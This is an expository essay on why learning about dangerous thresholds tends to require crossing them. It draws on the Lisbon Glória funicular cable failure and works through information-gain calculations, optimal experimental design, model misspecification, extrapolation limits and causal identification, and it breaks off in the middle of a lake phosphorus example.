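# Why learning about dangerous regimes tends to require entering them

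## The question, with a worked example of an unknown breaking point

A steel cable holds every load up to some limit and breaks above it. People who have only hung light loads on it may know very little about where that limit is. They could find out by adding weight until the cable breaks, but they would lose the cable and drop the load. A lake can behave in a similar way, taking in fertiliser from nearby fields with little visible effect until, past some level, algae take over. In both cases, people most want to know where the limit is, and safe experience doesn't show them.

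A *regime* is a range of conditions under which a system behaves in one characteristic way, and a *dangerous regime* is one in which serious harm occurs or is likely. The *threshold* is the unknown level, of load, fertiliser or anything else, beyond which the harm occurs. *Entry* means creating the dangerous conditions, on purpose or not, rather than calculating them, simulating them or observing from outside. The thesis is that learning about dangerous regimes tends to require entering them. It concerns evidence in general, and applies as much to a drug dose or a fishery as to a cable.

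### A cable in Lisbon

On 3 September 2025 a cable gave way on the Glória funicular, a street railway on a steep hill in Lisbon. Its two cars hang from opposite ends of one cable and balance each other's weight. The upper car ran away down the slope, left the rails and hit a building. Sixteen people died, according to the BBC's *Lisbon funicular crash initial report reveals litany of failings*.

The record up to that day looked reassuring. GPIAAF's *Nota Informativa Abertura de Investigação* (2025), the first notice from Portugal's accident investigators, gives the cable's breaking load as about 662 kilonewtons, or some 68 tonnes. The cable had a set life of 600 days, which the operator, Carris, thought left a good margin, but it broke on day 337. Portugal Resident's *Not fit to take passengers*, drawing on the investigators' preliminary report, says that identical cables had run without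 incident for 601 days on the same line and 606 days on a sister line. The load was not unusual either. The cars had room for 42 people each and held 27 and 33, and the cable had pulled full cars earlier that day. The morning's inspection reportedly found nothing wrong, though the investigators could not be certain that it took place. In any case, the break was inside a fitting that has to be dismantled before anyone can see into it.

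The brakes are the clearer example. They stopped the cars on every ordinary trip. When the cable failed, the driver of the upper car applied both the pneumatic brake and the hand brake, but the car kept accelerating because the brakes were too weak to hold a moving car without the other car's weight to balance it. The BBC reports that the emergency system had never been tested. The earlier stops had all happened with the cable intact, so they were no evidence of how the brakes would perform without it.

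### Three separate claims

People who say that one has to enter a danger to learn about it usually have three claims in mind, any of which can be true without the others.

*Extrapolation* means predicting outcomes under conditions outside the range of the data, and safe data alone do not determine those outcomes. Suppose that every load on a cable so far has been below 20% of its rated maximum. A cable that will break at 30% and a cable that will break at 90% would have produced the same record. If the breaking point doesn't change, another ten years at the same loads will not show which kind of cable it is.

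To *intervene* on a variable is to set it from outside, overriding its usual causes, rather than just noting the value it takes by itself. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) gives the minimal case, in which two quantities A and B go up and down together and observation alone cannot in general show whether A causes B or B causes A, however much data there is. Say that cables which stretch a lot also tend to have many broken wires. Stretching may break wires, or broken wires may let the cable stretch. A technician who stretches a sound cable on purpose and then counts the broken wires can learn whether stretching breaks them, which years of inspection records might never settle.

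That problem can arise well inside the familiar range, and the experiment that solves it can be harmless. It supports the case for entry only where a useful experiment requires the variable to take a dangerous value. The Glória is also an example of how little we may learn from an association alone. SOL's *O cabo avisou duas vezes e o fabricante também* (2026) reports that both of the line's cables of this type stretched so much during installation that workers had to cut a length off. The first then lasted its 601 days, and the second broke. By August 2026 the investigators had still not established what part, if any, the choice of cable had played.

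The remaining claim is that the most informative test one could run may be a dangerous one. This does not follow from the other two claims, because safe data could leave much unknown while some cheap and safe test could resolve most of it. Judging the claim requires a measure of how informative a test is.

### How much a test teaches

The usual measure starts from probabilities. A *prior* is the set of probabilities that someone assigns to the hypotheses before seeing the data, and a *posterior* is the set they assign afterwards. Entropy measures how much uncertainty such a set contains, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of it, and a hundred equally likely possibilities have log₂ 100, or about 6.644 bits. A test result that brings the entropy down has taught something, and the size of the drop is the information gain. Nobody knows the result in advance, so to compare tests beforehand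 one averages over the results that might come. The average is the *expected information gain*:

EIG(x) = H(θ) − E_y[ H(θ | y, x) ]

Here x is the test, which is the load the engineer applies, θ is the unknown threshold, and y is the result, whether the cable holds or breaks. H(θ) is the entropy of the prior, and H(θ | y, x) is the entropy of the posterior after the engineer runs test x and sees result y. E_y denotes the average of the posterior entropy over the possible results, each weighted by its probability under the prior.

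Lindley introduced the measure in 1956, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, for experiments meant to gain knowledge and not to reach a decision. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) calls it the most common criterion in Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that chooses experiments by calculation, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) also describes it as widely used. Because Lindley's purpose was to gain knowledge, the formula has no term for harm and treats a broken cable only as a result. Rainforth and colleagues also warn that the method works only as well as its model matches reality. If an engineer's prior leaves out the true value, the formula will still produce a number, but that number may be badly wrong.

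In the cable example, the load is scaled so that 0 is no load and 1 is a load that is sure to break the cable. The engineer has no idea where in between the threshold lies, so every position is equally likely. A test at level x breaks the cable if the threshold lies below x, which has probability x. If the scale is divided into 100 equal slots, the prior entropy is 6.644 bits.

Take a test at 0.05. With probability 0.95 the cable holds, which rules out the five lowest slots and leaves 95, with an entropy of 6.570 bits. With probability 0.05 it breaks, which leaves only those five slots, with an entropy of 2.322 bits. The weighted average of the two is 6.358 bits, so the expected gain is 6.644 − 6.358, or about 0.29 bits. The number of slots makes no difference, because finer slots add the same amount to the entropy before and after. In general, for this example,

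EIG(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

which is the binary entropy of x, the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability x. It is no accident that a coin turns up. Once the threshold and the load are given, the result is certain, so the test teaches exactly as much about the threshold as the engineer was unsure about the result. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) treats the general version, a special case in which the best test is simply the one with the most uncertain outcome.

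| Test level, and chance of breaking | Gain if the cable holds (bits) | Gain if it breaks (bits) | Expected gain (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 4.32 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The test at 0.5 has about twelve times the expected information gain of the test at 0.01, and it is fifty times as likely to break the cable. It is also the most informative single test, because the expected gain peaks at even odds, where the result is hardest to predict.

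Once the cable has held at 0.05, repeating that test or running one at a lower level has an expected gain of zero. Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues (2025) find the same thing in a much richer model in *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points*. Their decision-maker draws on a reserve that also fluctuates at random, and knows that a tipping point lies somewhere below but not where. While the reserve stays above its lowest level so far, the decision-maker runs no immediate risk of tipping and learns nothing more about where the tipping point is. Both the risk and the learning resume when the reserve falls to a new low.

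This is probably the neatest formal statement of the thesis, but it assumes a fixed threshold. On the Glória the threshold seems to have moved. The broken ends of the cable show that ruptures built up gradually, and the cable finally failed under a kind of load it had carried many times. If the threshold can move, a familiar load is no longer certain to be safe, so we do learn something by carrying it again.

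### What is left after a failure

So far a break has been just one of two results. It matters a great deal what the break leaves behind.

A failure is *recoverable* if the learner can get back to where it started. An engineer who snaps a sample of cable in a test rig can fetch another. A failure is *damaging* if it does lasting harm but leaves someone who can learn from it and act on the lesson. The Glória accident was damaging. Afterwards all of Lisbon's cable cars went out of service pending safety checks, and the investigators recommended a review of whether the brakes on such lines can stop the cars if the cable fails. The tipping point in the model of Décamps and colleagues can be damaging too, since the decision-maker may carry on afterwards with a worse version of the same problem. A failure is *terminal* if it leaves no learner. One event can be both, since the accident was damaging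 for the city but terminal for the passengers who died.

Research on machine learning mostly distinguishes only between recoverable and irrecoverable errors. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, which covers terminal failures and many other harmful ones. They point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. Under that assumption, an algorithm can try every behaviour and keep what works, but this would be an unacceptable way for a surgical robot to learn.

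*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and nothing beforehand indicates which is which. An agent that picks the wrong action learns the answer but can no longer use it. The paper lists three ways to avoid this problem: assume that every error is recoverable, give the agent prior knowledge, or let it ask someone who knows better.

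Terminal failure also changes how one should read the table, because the formula averages over both results as if someone would survive to read either one. In the test at 0.05, about three quarters of the expected gain comes from the unlikely case in which the cable breaks. If the break kills the only person running the test, the expected gain he can use falls from 0.29 bits to 0.07. This figure does not account for the loss of his life.

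### Four views

Some people think entry is necessary. In their view, knowledge gained outside the dangerous regime is no longer enough near the threshold, so somebody has to cross it before anybody knows what lies beyond. Others think prior knowledge can replace entry. They argue that an engineer who knew the weight of the Glória's cars, the slope of the street and the force of the brakes could have calculated that the brakes would not hold. A third group would rely on *stand-ins*, which are things studied in place of the dangerous regime, such as a computer simulation or a sample of the cable in a test rig. Still others think a cautious decision-maker can keep every load low enough that they never need to know where the threshold is.

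These views differ on two points. The first is whether evidence from outside a dangerous regime can apply inside it. Those who trust calculation or stand-ins think it often can, but they need to explain why the same law, or the same behaviour of the sample, should still hold past the threshold. The second is whether anyone needs to know where the threshold is. Those who favour caution can accept that it is unknown and argue that good decisions don't depend on finding it. But they need grounds for believing that the familiar range is safe, and a long run of trips without an accident did not provide them in Lisbon.

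## The view that the most informative tests are the dangerous ones

In the cable example, the test with the highest expected information gain had an even chance of breaking the cable. People who think that learning about a dangerous regime requires entering it often generalize from this to the claim that a test is more informative the closer it comes to disaster. The mathematics supports much of this claim, though how much depends on which quantity is unknown, how noisy the results are and who survives to read them.

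### Tests that are worth exactly nothing

There is a second way to write the expected information gain, which gives the same number:

EIG(x) = H(y | x) − E_θ[ H(y | θ, x) ]

The first term is how unsure the engineer is about the result of test x. The second is how unsure the engineer would still be, on average, after learning the true value of θ. This remaining uncertainty comes from noise. If a gauge shows random digits, its reading is very hard to predict, but knowing θ would not make it any easier, so the two terms are equal and the engineer learns nothing about θ from the reading.

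A test can distinguish between rival hypotheses only if they predict different outcomes, so no safe test can distinguish between hypotheses that agree under all safe conditions. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the result's probability under one to its probability under the other. For these hypotheses that ratio is 1 in every safe test, so repeating safe tests never changes the odds.

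Take again a cable that may break at 30% or at 90% of its rated maximum, and add the possibility that it breaks at 10%, with all three equally probable. If the cable then holds a load of 20%, that rules out the 10% hypothesis and leaves the other two as likely as each other. (Oddly, the probability that the cable breaks at 30% has risen from a third to a half, although nothing has gone wrong.)

Lee and Harper (2012), in *Basic Experiment Planning via Information Metrics*, state a rule closely related to this one, which they call a zero information principle: a step that changes no prediction has no information value. They apply it to an imaginary robot geneticist that grows peas, and point out that if the robot gives its current theory a probability of exactly 1, every experiment to test that theory has an expected information yield of zero, because the robot has already ruled out any result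 that would count against it. A calculated gain of zero may therefore mean either that the hypotheses all predict the same result or that the calculation left out those that predict a different one.

The rule provides a strong argument for entering dangerous regimes. Long experience under safe conditions has already ruled out the hypotheses that made wrong predictions about them. The remaining hypotheses mostly agree about safe conditions, so they differ mostly about other conditions. Strictly, though, this is an argument for trying untested conditions, which need not be dangerous. In Lee and Harper's example, the great surprise is a harmless pea plant with white flowers. The first white flower among the purple ones carries 83 bits of what they call potential information, which is the room for improvement in the robot's predictions.

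### A threshold, a line and a dose

For a fixed threshold, the gain peaks at even odds of a break, as it did for the cable. The best load is therefore the median of the prior, since the threshold is equally likely to be above or below it. An engineer who is sure that the threshold lies between 0.8 and 1, and considers every value in that range equally likely, should test at 0.9. Better knowledge changes the best load, but testing at that load still has a 50% chance of breaking the cable.

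The same goes for the next test, because each result leaves a new median. An engineer who runs the best test five times, with a supply of identical cables, narrows the threshold to a thirty-second of its original range and has a 97% chance of breaking at least one cable. The peak is fairly flat, however, so a test with a 30% chance of a break still has an expected gain of 0.88 bits.

Many quantities change gradually and have no threshold. The simplest model for them is a straight line with constant noise, y = a + bx + noise. Statisticians often choose tests for such a model by D-optimality, which Atkinson and Woods (2015) describe in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* as the most widely used criterion. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which makes the joint region of uncertainty about a and b as small as possible. With Gaussian noise and a vague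 prior, this is practically the same as maximising expected information gain. For the line, the determinant grows with the sum of the squared distances between the test levels and their average, and that sum is largest when half of the tests are at each end of the permitted range.

If only the lowest fifth of the range is safe, the squared distances shrink by a factor of 25, and the engineer needs 25 times as many tests to know the slope equally well. Predictions for the far end lose even more precision. But unlike safe tests of a threshold, which can be worthless, safe tests of a line always give some information, because two different lines agree at one point at most. The design puts the tests at the ends of the range whether or not the ends are dangerous, and whoever set the range decided how dangerous they are.

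The logistic curve, the usual model for how likely a dose is to have an effect, lies somewhere between a threshold and a line. If μ is the proportion of subjects that respond at dose x, then

log( μ / (1 − μ) ) = θ₀ + θ₁x

Atkinson and Woods cite a textbook case, a set of data from 1935 on groups of about 60 beetles exposed to eight levels of an insecticide. Each beetle contributes information in proportion to μ(1 − μ), where μ is its probability of dying. This is highest at a dose that kills half the beetles and close to zero at a dose that kills nearly all or nearly none. As with the line, moving the doses apart helps to estimate the slope but makes the results more predictable. For two doses at a distance z on either side of the midpoint, measured in log odds, the determinant is proportional to the square of z·μ(1 − μ), which peaks at z = 1.5434. The best design therefore gives half the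 beetles a dose that kills about 17.6% of them and the other half a dose that kills about 82.4%. Overall, it kills half the beetles, just as the best threshold test breaks half the cables.

*On the Number of Support Points of Maximin and Bayesian Optimal Designs* (Braess and Dette, 2007) shows that when the slope is known but the midpoint is not, the best single dose is the midpoint itself, where the response is 50%. But the experimenter doesn't know where that is. The paper also proves that as the prior gets wider, the number of different doses the best design needs grows without limit. So an experimenter who knows very little should spread the tests out, and some of them will land where little happens.

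*Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (2009) proves that if a safety limit keeps all permitted doses on one side of the curve's midpoint, an optimal two-dose design can always include the permitted dose nearest the midpoint. For example, if no dose may affect more than 5% of subjects, the best pair of doses has response rates of 5% and about 0.7%, and needs about twelve times as many subjects as the unrestricted design for the same precision. That figure assumes that the curve stays logistic at higher doses, which is hard to check from doses at which hardly anyone responds.

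### If only the survivors count

All these figures include what the experimenter learns from a disaster, but no experimenter survives a terminal disaster to learn from it. Surprisingly, leaving that case out of the sum makes cautious tests look worse.

Let q be the chance of survival, so that the chance of catastrophe is 1 − q. A survivor learns that the threshold lies above the level tested, which is worth log₂(1/q) bits. In the other case nobody learns anything. The expected gain that someone can actually use is therefore

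q log₂(1/q)

The derivative of this is proportional to −ln q − 1, which equals zero at q = 1/e, or about 0.37. This is the maximum, so the favoured test now has about a 63% chance of catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe | Gain if both results count (bits) | Gain if only survival counts (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
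| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The peak moves towards danger because more surprising results are more informative. In a mild test the catastrophe is the surprising result, so leaving it out removes most of the test's value. Leaving it out matters much less in a severe test, where survival is the surprising result and supplies about 71% of the gain at a risk of 90%. By this measure, a test with a 99% chance of killing its operator is almost as good as one with a 5% chance.

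The result holds for any prior, not just the even one in the cable example, if we measure how much we learn from a test outcome by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between posterior and prior. This divergence is a standard measure of how far the probabilities have moved, and its average over the possible outcomes is again the expected information gain.

Nobody should choose a test this way. The calculation gives an experimenter who dies a score of zero, the same as one who tests nothing. Caution has to come from counting the harm separately, which leaving the dead out of the average doesn't do. If a colleague can read the result from a safe distance, both results count again, and the most informative test is again the one where they are equally likely.

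### Where a dangerous test teaches little

When a single test is used to find a cable's breaking point, a load that is sure to break the cable has an expected information gain of zero, the same as no load at all, because the result is known beforehand. The stronger claim people sometimes make, that the most informative experiment is one sure to cause the catastrophe, is therefore false for a single test of a threshold.

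Atkinson and Woods give an example of testing at doses where the outcome is almost certain. They take the two doses that would be best for a shallow logistic curve, with a slope of 0.5, and use them on a steep one with a slope of 2. Almost everyone responds to the high dose and almost no one to the low dose. The design's efficiency is 5.72%, so the experimenter needs about 17 times as many subjects as with the right doses. The opposite mistake is much less serious, since the best doses for the steep curve still have an efficiency of 41.52% on the shallow one.

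However, a test that is certain to break the cable can still be informative. An engineer who adds weight slowly and notes the load at which the cable breaks learns the threshold to within one slot, which gives the full 6.64 bits in the example with 100 slots. Slow loading is a long series of small tests, each with an uncertain result. This is probably the strongest argument for entering a dangerous regime when failure is recoverable, as with a sample in a test rig, but it does not apply to someone who would not survive the break.

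A catastrophe may also destroy the instruments. People outside can still infer from a failed sensor that the cable broke, provided that sensors don't fail for other reasons. Suppose that a break always destroys the sensor, and that the sensor also fails in one in five tests where the cable holds. A test with even odds of a break then yields 0.61 bits instead of 1. These failures don't favor milder loads, because the most informative test now has a slightly higher chance of a break, 56%. The bigger loss is in the details, such as which strand broke first or how fast the car was moving. Someone who wanted to know how the disaster unfolds would enter the dangerous regime to learn those details.

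Often the question does not concern the threshold. Braess and Dette consider a quantity that decays exponentially at an unknown rate, with constant measurement noise. The best time to measure it is when about 37% is left. If the quantity is a drug in the bloodstream, the experimenter chooses when to draw blood, and no time need be more dangerous than another. Lee and Harper make a related point about targeted questions. If the white flowers turn out to be caused by the weather, we learn nothing about inheritance from crossing the plants, however surprising the flowers were.

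The most important exception in practice is that rival hypotheses seldom agree exactly. A cable that will break at 30% of its rated maximum may stretch slightly more under a 10% load than one that will break at 90%. Suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely, and the average readings they predict differ by a tenth of the standard deviation of a single reading. One safe test is then expected to yield only about 0.0018 bits of information.

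Such tests add up, however. The average of n independent readings has a standard deviation 1/√n times that of a single reading. The engineer picks whichever hypothesis predicts a value closer to this average, and picks wrongly if the average strays past the halfway point, which is 0.05 of the noise away from the true value. For a 5% chance of error each way, the halfway point has to be 1.645 standard deviations off:

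0.05 = 1.645 / √n, so n ≈ 1,080

About 1,080 safe tests will distinguish the two cables. A single load of 50% would distinguish them without error, but with an even chance of losing the cable.

Halving the difference between the predicted averages quadruples the number of tests needed. If the averages differ by a hundredth of the noise, the engineer needs about 108,000 tests. The calculation also assumes that measurement errors cancel out. If the predictions differ by a tenth of the noise, a gauge that always reads wrong by a twentieth of the noise can put the average halfway between them, and more readings won't help. Many tests outside the dangerous regime can therefore replace entering it only if the instruments are more accurate than the difference they have to detect.

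### When the model is wrong

The gains calculated so far depend on the model being correct. If none of the hypotheses under consideration is true, which is called *misspecification*, a design that is optimal under the model can be a bad one.

In one experiment in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026) fit a straight line to noisy data from the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x². Suppose x can run from 0 to 4. The D-optimal design for a line puts half the tests at 0 and half at 4. The average result is 1 at both, so the fitted line is flat, while the true curve climbs to 3 in the middle. More tests at the two ends will only make the engineer surer of the flat line. Atkinson and Woods warn that designs of this kind offer no way to check the model, because they use only as many test levels as it has unknowns. A few tests at 2 would expose the mistake, but 2 would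 be the least informative place to test if the line were correct. Testing only at the mild end would also mislead the engineer, since tests at 0 and 1 give a line that predicts 7 at x = 4, where the true value is 1.

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, show the same kind of failure in a search for two hidden signal sources. An algorithm chooses 30 places, one after another, to measure the signal's strength. With a correct model, the standard method of maximising expected information gain clusters measurements around both sources. When the data include corrupted readings that the model does not allow for, the method explores too little and fails to locate both sources.

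Their remedy replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss function, which can give less weight to readings that look like outliers, and uses the same function to choose tests. This version found both sources. In a simulated drug study with five blood samples, it often did best when outliers were as common as good readings, but it fell behind the standard method when the model was right. In their linear regression experiment, most of the methods, robust or not, still tested at the ends of the range.

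The 2026 paper *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* treats the choice of a test as a game in which nature may distort the data within a set limit. The parameter α measures trust in the model, with 1 meaning full trust. Full trust produced overconfident posteriors in both of the paper's experiments. In one, a linear regression, the real noise had more extreme values than the model's Gaussian noise. At full trust, the typical error was 0.682 with random tests and 0.257 with tests chosen by the standard method. Lower trust reduced the error only to 0.247, so the standard choice of tests was nearly as good as the robust one here.

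The other experiment divided 100 subjects between two groups, A and B, whose results varied more than the model allowed. At full trust the best split gave 41 subjects to A. At α = 0.147 it gave A none at all, and the typical error fell from 0.106 to 0.071. Distrust of the model had made the design more extreme, in the sense of lopsided, and it had helped. (Too much distrust was harmful. At α = 0.011 the error rose to 0.120.)

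Other proposals change different parts of the calculation. *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (2023) adds a separate model of how the data are generated, and illustrates this with linear, count and time-to-event data. Yang, Dong and Wu (2026), in *Bayesian Experimental Design for Model Discrepancy Calibration*, compare the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn the prior into the posterior. In a source-location problem, KL located the source faster when the model was right, but when the model was wrong it tended to concentrate probability in the wrong places, while Wasserstein kept more of it near the truth. The difference narrowed when Yang and colleagues chose tests by their expected gain, as a real experimenter must.

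The Wasserstein distance has its own fault, because it rewards answers near the edge of the prior. With a uniform prior from −1 to 1, certainty that the answer is 0 scores 0.58 by Yang and colleagues' formula. Assigning equal probability to 0.3 and 0.7 scores 0.65, even though the experimenter knows less.

Neither of these changes makes a milder load the best test of the cable. With the even prior of the cable example, the expected Wasserstein distance is proportional to x(1 − x), which also peaks at even odds. The maximin criterion gives 1 bit at even odds for every value of α, and at α = 0.5 it cuts the value of the mild test at 0.05 from 0.29 bits to 0.14. It penalises tests whose gain varies a lot between results, and the mild test usually yields very little but occasionally a great deal. Both calculations still assume that the cable breaks above a fixed threshold and never below it,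 so they don't account for a cable that weakens with use.

Tang and colleagues come closest to arguing for ordinary tests. They split a fitted model's error into three parts: the gap between the truth and the best version of the model, which no data can close; the gap between that best version and the fitted one; and a term that depends on whether these two errors add up or offset each other. They also prove an upper bound on the total error that grows as the tests become less representative of the conditions in which people will use the model. Their method therefore multiplies the expected information gain by two factors, one that gives more weight to representative tests and one that gives more weight to tests where the errors are likely to offset each other.

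When the model was misspecified, the method beat the standard one in all three experiments: the fitted line, a search for signal sources and a drug study. But in the search and the drug study, it also chose the least representative tests of all the methods compared, so its advantage there did not come from keeping to ordinary conditions.

Whether a test is "representative" also depends on what it is meant to predict. An operator would have a reason to test ordinary loads to predict ordinary trips on the Glória. By the same rule, if the goal is to know what the brakes will do after the cable snaps, the operator would have a reason to test them with the cable off.

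## The view that safe data cannot settle what happens in danger

There are two arguments against relying on ordinary trips, however many, to show how the Glória's brakes would perform with the cable off. People often confuse them because both seem to lead to the same advice, which is to test the brakes in that condition.

The argument from extrapolation is that safe data cover only the safe regime, and many laws that fit them equally well make different predictions outside it. The argument from identification is that records of a system left alone often don't *identify* the effect of intervening in it, meaning that even an unlimited amount of such data wouldn't be enough to work out the effect.

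### Two laws that agree until it matters

Suppose that a lake's algae grow in proportion to the fertiliser that runs into it. On suitable scales, the algae level y then equals the fertiliser level x. Nobody has ever let x rise above 1. Now consider a rival law:

y = x, if x ≤ 1

y = x + 5(x − 1)², if x > 1

At x = 2, the simple law predicts 2 and the rival predicts 7. They make the same predictions up to x = 1, so no safe measurement changes their relative odds.

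Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a general version that also covers laws that nearly agree. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) difference between two laws over the tested range, and let each of n measurements have noise with standard deviation σ. Whatever method someone uses to choose between the laws, under at least one of them the chance of choosing correctly is no more than

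Φ( √n ε / 2σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For the two lake laws ε is 0, so the limit is Φ(0) = 0.5, a coin toss, for ten measurements or ten million. If the laws differ by a tenth of the noise, 1,080 measurements bring the limit to 95%, the same figures as for the two cables that stretch slightly differently. The limit also applies to cross-validation, the common practice of checking a fitted model against data held back from the fitting, because the held-back data come from the same range.

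Data from just past the edge of the tested range can distinguish the two laws. At x = 1.2 the simple law predicts 1.2 and the rival 1.4. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, four measurements at that point will pick out the right law with a probability of about 98%. This is a good argument for going a little way in, but it works here because the rival law bends exactly at the edge. If the bend came at 1.5, measurements at 1.2 would be as useless as measurements at 0.5. Someone who has never been past 1 doesn't know where the bend is, or whether 1.2 is still safe.

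Aguilar and colleagues also ran experiments with laws that only nearly agree. Between −π and π, a sine wave and a certain ninth-degree polynomial differ by less than 1.1%, but at 3π the sine wave is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. The researchers trained two identical neural networks on the sine wave between −π and π, giving one the raw number x and the other sin x and cos x. Both had an average error of 0.3% in that range. Between π and 3π, the first network's error rose to 155.9%, while the second's stayed at 0.3%. The second network could extrapolate because its inputs more or less contained the answer. The first network's training error gave no sign that it would fail.

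TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on other data, continued the polynomial's data as a sine wave. Its error was 9.5% against the sine wave and 99.8% against the polynomial that had produced the data. If the data had come from the sine wave, the same behavior would have looked like forecasting skill.

### The price when the form of the law is right

If the form of the law is known and only its coefficients are missing, safe data do identify what happens in danger, but a precise prediction can require a great many measurements. The statisticians Hoel and Levine worked out this requirement for polynomials in 1964, and *Some overview on unbiased interpolation and extrapolation designs* (Broniatowski and Celant, 2018) goes through the derivation.

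Scale the tested range to run from −1 to 1, so that a point c lies c half-widths from the centre. Someone takes n measurements, each with noise variance σ². If they took all n at a single point, the average would have a variance of σ²/n, which serves as the basic variance. For a polynomial of degree k, the least possible variance of an unbiased prediction at a point c outside the range is

(σ²/n) × T_k(c)²

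Here T_k is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree k. The first three are T₁(c) = c, T₂(c) = 2c² − 1 and T₃(c) = 4c³ − 3c. The table gives the variance as a multiple of the basic variance.

| Degree of the polynomial | At c = 1.5 | At c = 2 | At c = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (straight line) | 2.25 | 4 | 25 |
| 2 | 12.25 | 49 | 2,401 |
| 3 | 81 | 676 | 235,225 |

The cubic at c = 2 shows where such numbers come from. Four points fix a cubic, and the best four levels at which to measure are −1, −½, ½ and 1. If the average readings there are y₁, y₂, y₃ and y₄, the prediction is

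−2.5y₁ + 6y₂ − 10y₃ + 7.5y₄

The coefficients add up to 1, as they must to predict a constant law correctly, but they are large and alternate in sign. An error of 0.1 in y₃ becomes an error of 1 in the prediction. The best plan therefore has the most measurements where the coefficient is largest in magnitude. For 52 measurements with a noise variance of 1, it puts 5, 12, 20 and 15 at the four levels, and the prediction has a variance of 676/52, or 13. Broniatowski and Celant compare this with 13 measurements at each of four evenly spaced levels, which give a variance of about 20. Good planning reduces the variance by about a third, but the prediction's standard error is still 3.6 times that of a single reading.

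Matching one measurement at c = 2 takes 676 measurements in the safe range if the curve is a cubic, but only four if it is a straight line. If the measurement at c = 2 would mean losing a lake, taking 676 safe ones may well be better. At c = 5, a cubic would require 235,225 safe measurements.

All this assumes that the polynomial's degree is correct, which Broniatowski and Celant call a strong assumption. For example, T₃(x) stays between −1 and 1 when x does, so a cubic term of 0.05 × T₃(x) changes the safe readings by at most 0.05, which 52 readings with a noise of 1 are unlikely to reveal. But the same term adds 1.3 at c = 2 and about 24 at c = 5. The best plan, like the D-optimal design for a line, also has no spare level that could help detect a wrong degree.

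### What newer theories of extrapolation assume

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, a review by Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), begins with the general difficulty that where there are no data there is no information, so any guarantee needs further assumptions. Researchers have recently worked mostly on finding assumptions that are weaker than assuming a fixed polynomial but still strong enough to be useful.

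Extreme value theory is the oldest of these approaches. It says that for most familiar distributions, the values above a high level u follow roughly the same family of curves:

P(X > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/s)^(−1/γ)

Here s sets the scale and γ sets how heavy the tail is. A hydrologist can estimate both from a river's moderately high peaks and then calculate how often much higher ones will occur. Suppose s is 0.5 metres for peaks above 5 metres. One in a thousand of those peaks will then exceed 6.9 metres if γ is −0.2, 8.5 metres if γ is 0 and 12.5 metres if γ is 0.2. With 25 peaks, the standard error of γ is about 0.2, so the hydrologist can hardly tell which of these heights is right. The theory also assumes that extreme peaks come from the same distribution as moderate ones. If the river bursts its banks at 7 metres and spreads over the fields, it has entered a new regime and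 the formula no longer applies.

Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, assume instead that the noise enters before the law acts on the input, so that y = g(x + noise), whereas ordinary regression has y = g(x) + noise. They show that a model can then extrapolate where ordinary least squares falls short, given further assumptions such as that g always rises or always falls. For example, if a cable's nominal load is never above 1 tonne but jolts sometimes push the real load to 1.3, the scatter in the readings at a nominal 1 tonne holds some information about what happens at 1.3. One could say that the cable has already been past 1 tonne without anyone noticing. This seems to be a real gain, but the extrapolation reaches only about as far as the jolts do unless g has a simple form beyond them.

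Extrapolation can also be a problem when every input stays within its tested range. The laws y = a + b and y = a + b + 5ab agree whenever a or b is zero. If a and b are doses of two drugs, trials of each drug alone cannot show whether they are dangerous together. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) deals with this kind of data, where only one input at a time is nonzero. To predict the effects of untested combinations, it assumes that the inputs act through weighted sums and that noise enters those sums before a curve transforms them.

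Other papers rely on the smoothness of the law. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee extrapolation, based on how smooth the law is and how far the new case lies outside the data. *ANGLE* (2026) assumes that laws are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. Two analytic laws that agree throughout the tested range agree everywhere. This assumption rules out the lake's rival law, which has a bend at 1. But the sine wave and the ninth-degree polynomial are both analytic, and with noisy readings, telling them apart may still take an impractical number of measurements.

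### The same records with different causes

Suppose now that a scientist has records from many lakes, including some with very high phosphorus levels, so the range of the data is not a problem. Let X be the phosphorus in the water and Y the amount of algae, both scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.6. What happens if somebody adds phosphorus to an average lake until X is 3?

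If phosphorus feeds the algae, then Y = 0.6X + noise, and setting X to 3 gives an expected Y of 1.8. If instead rotting algae cause the lake bed to release phosphorus, then X = 0.6Y + noise. Adding phosphorus overrides that equation and does not affect the algae, so the expected Y is 0. It is also 0 if warm weather raises both and neither affects the other.

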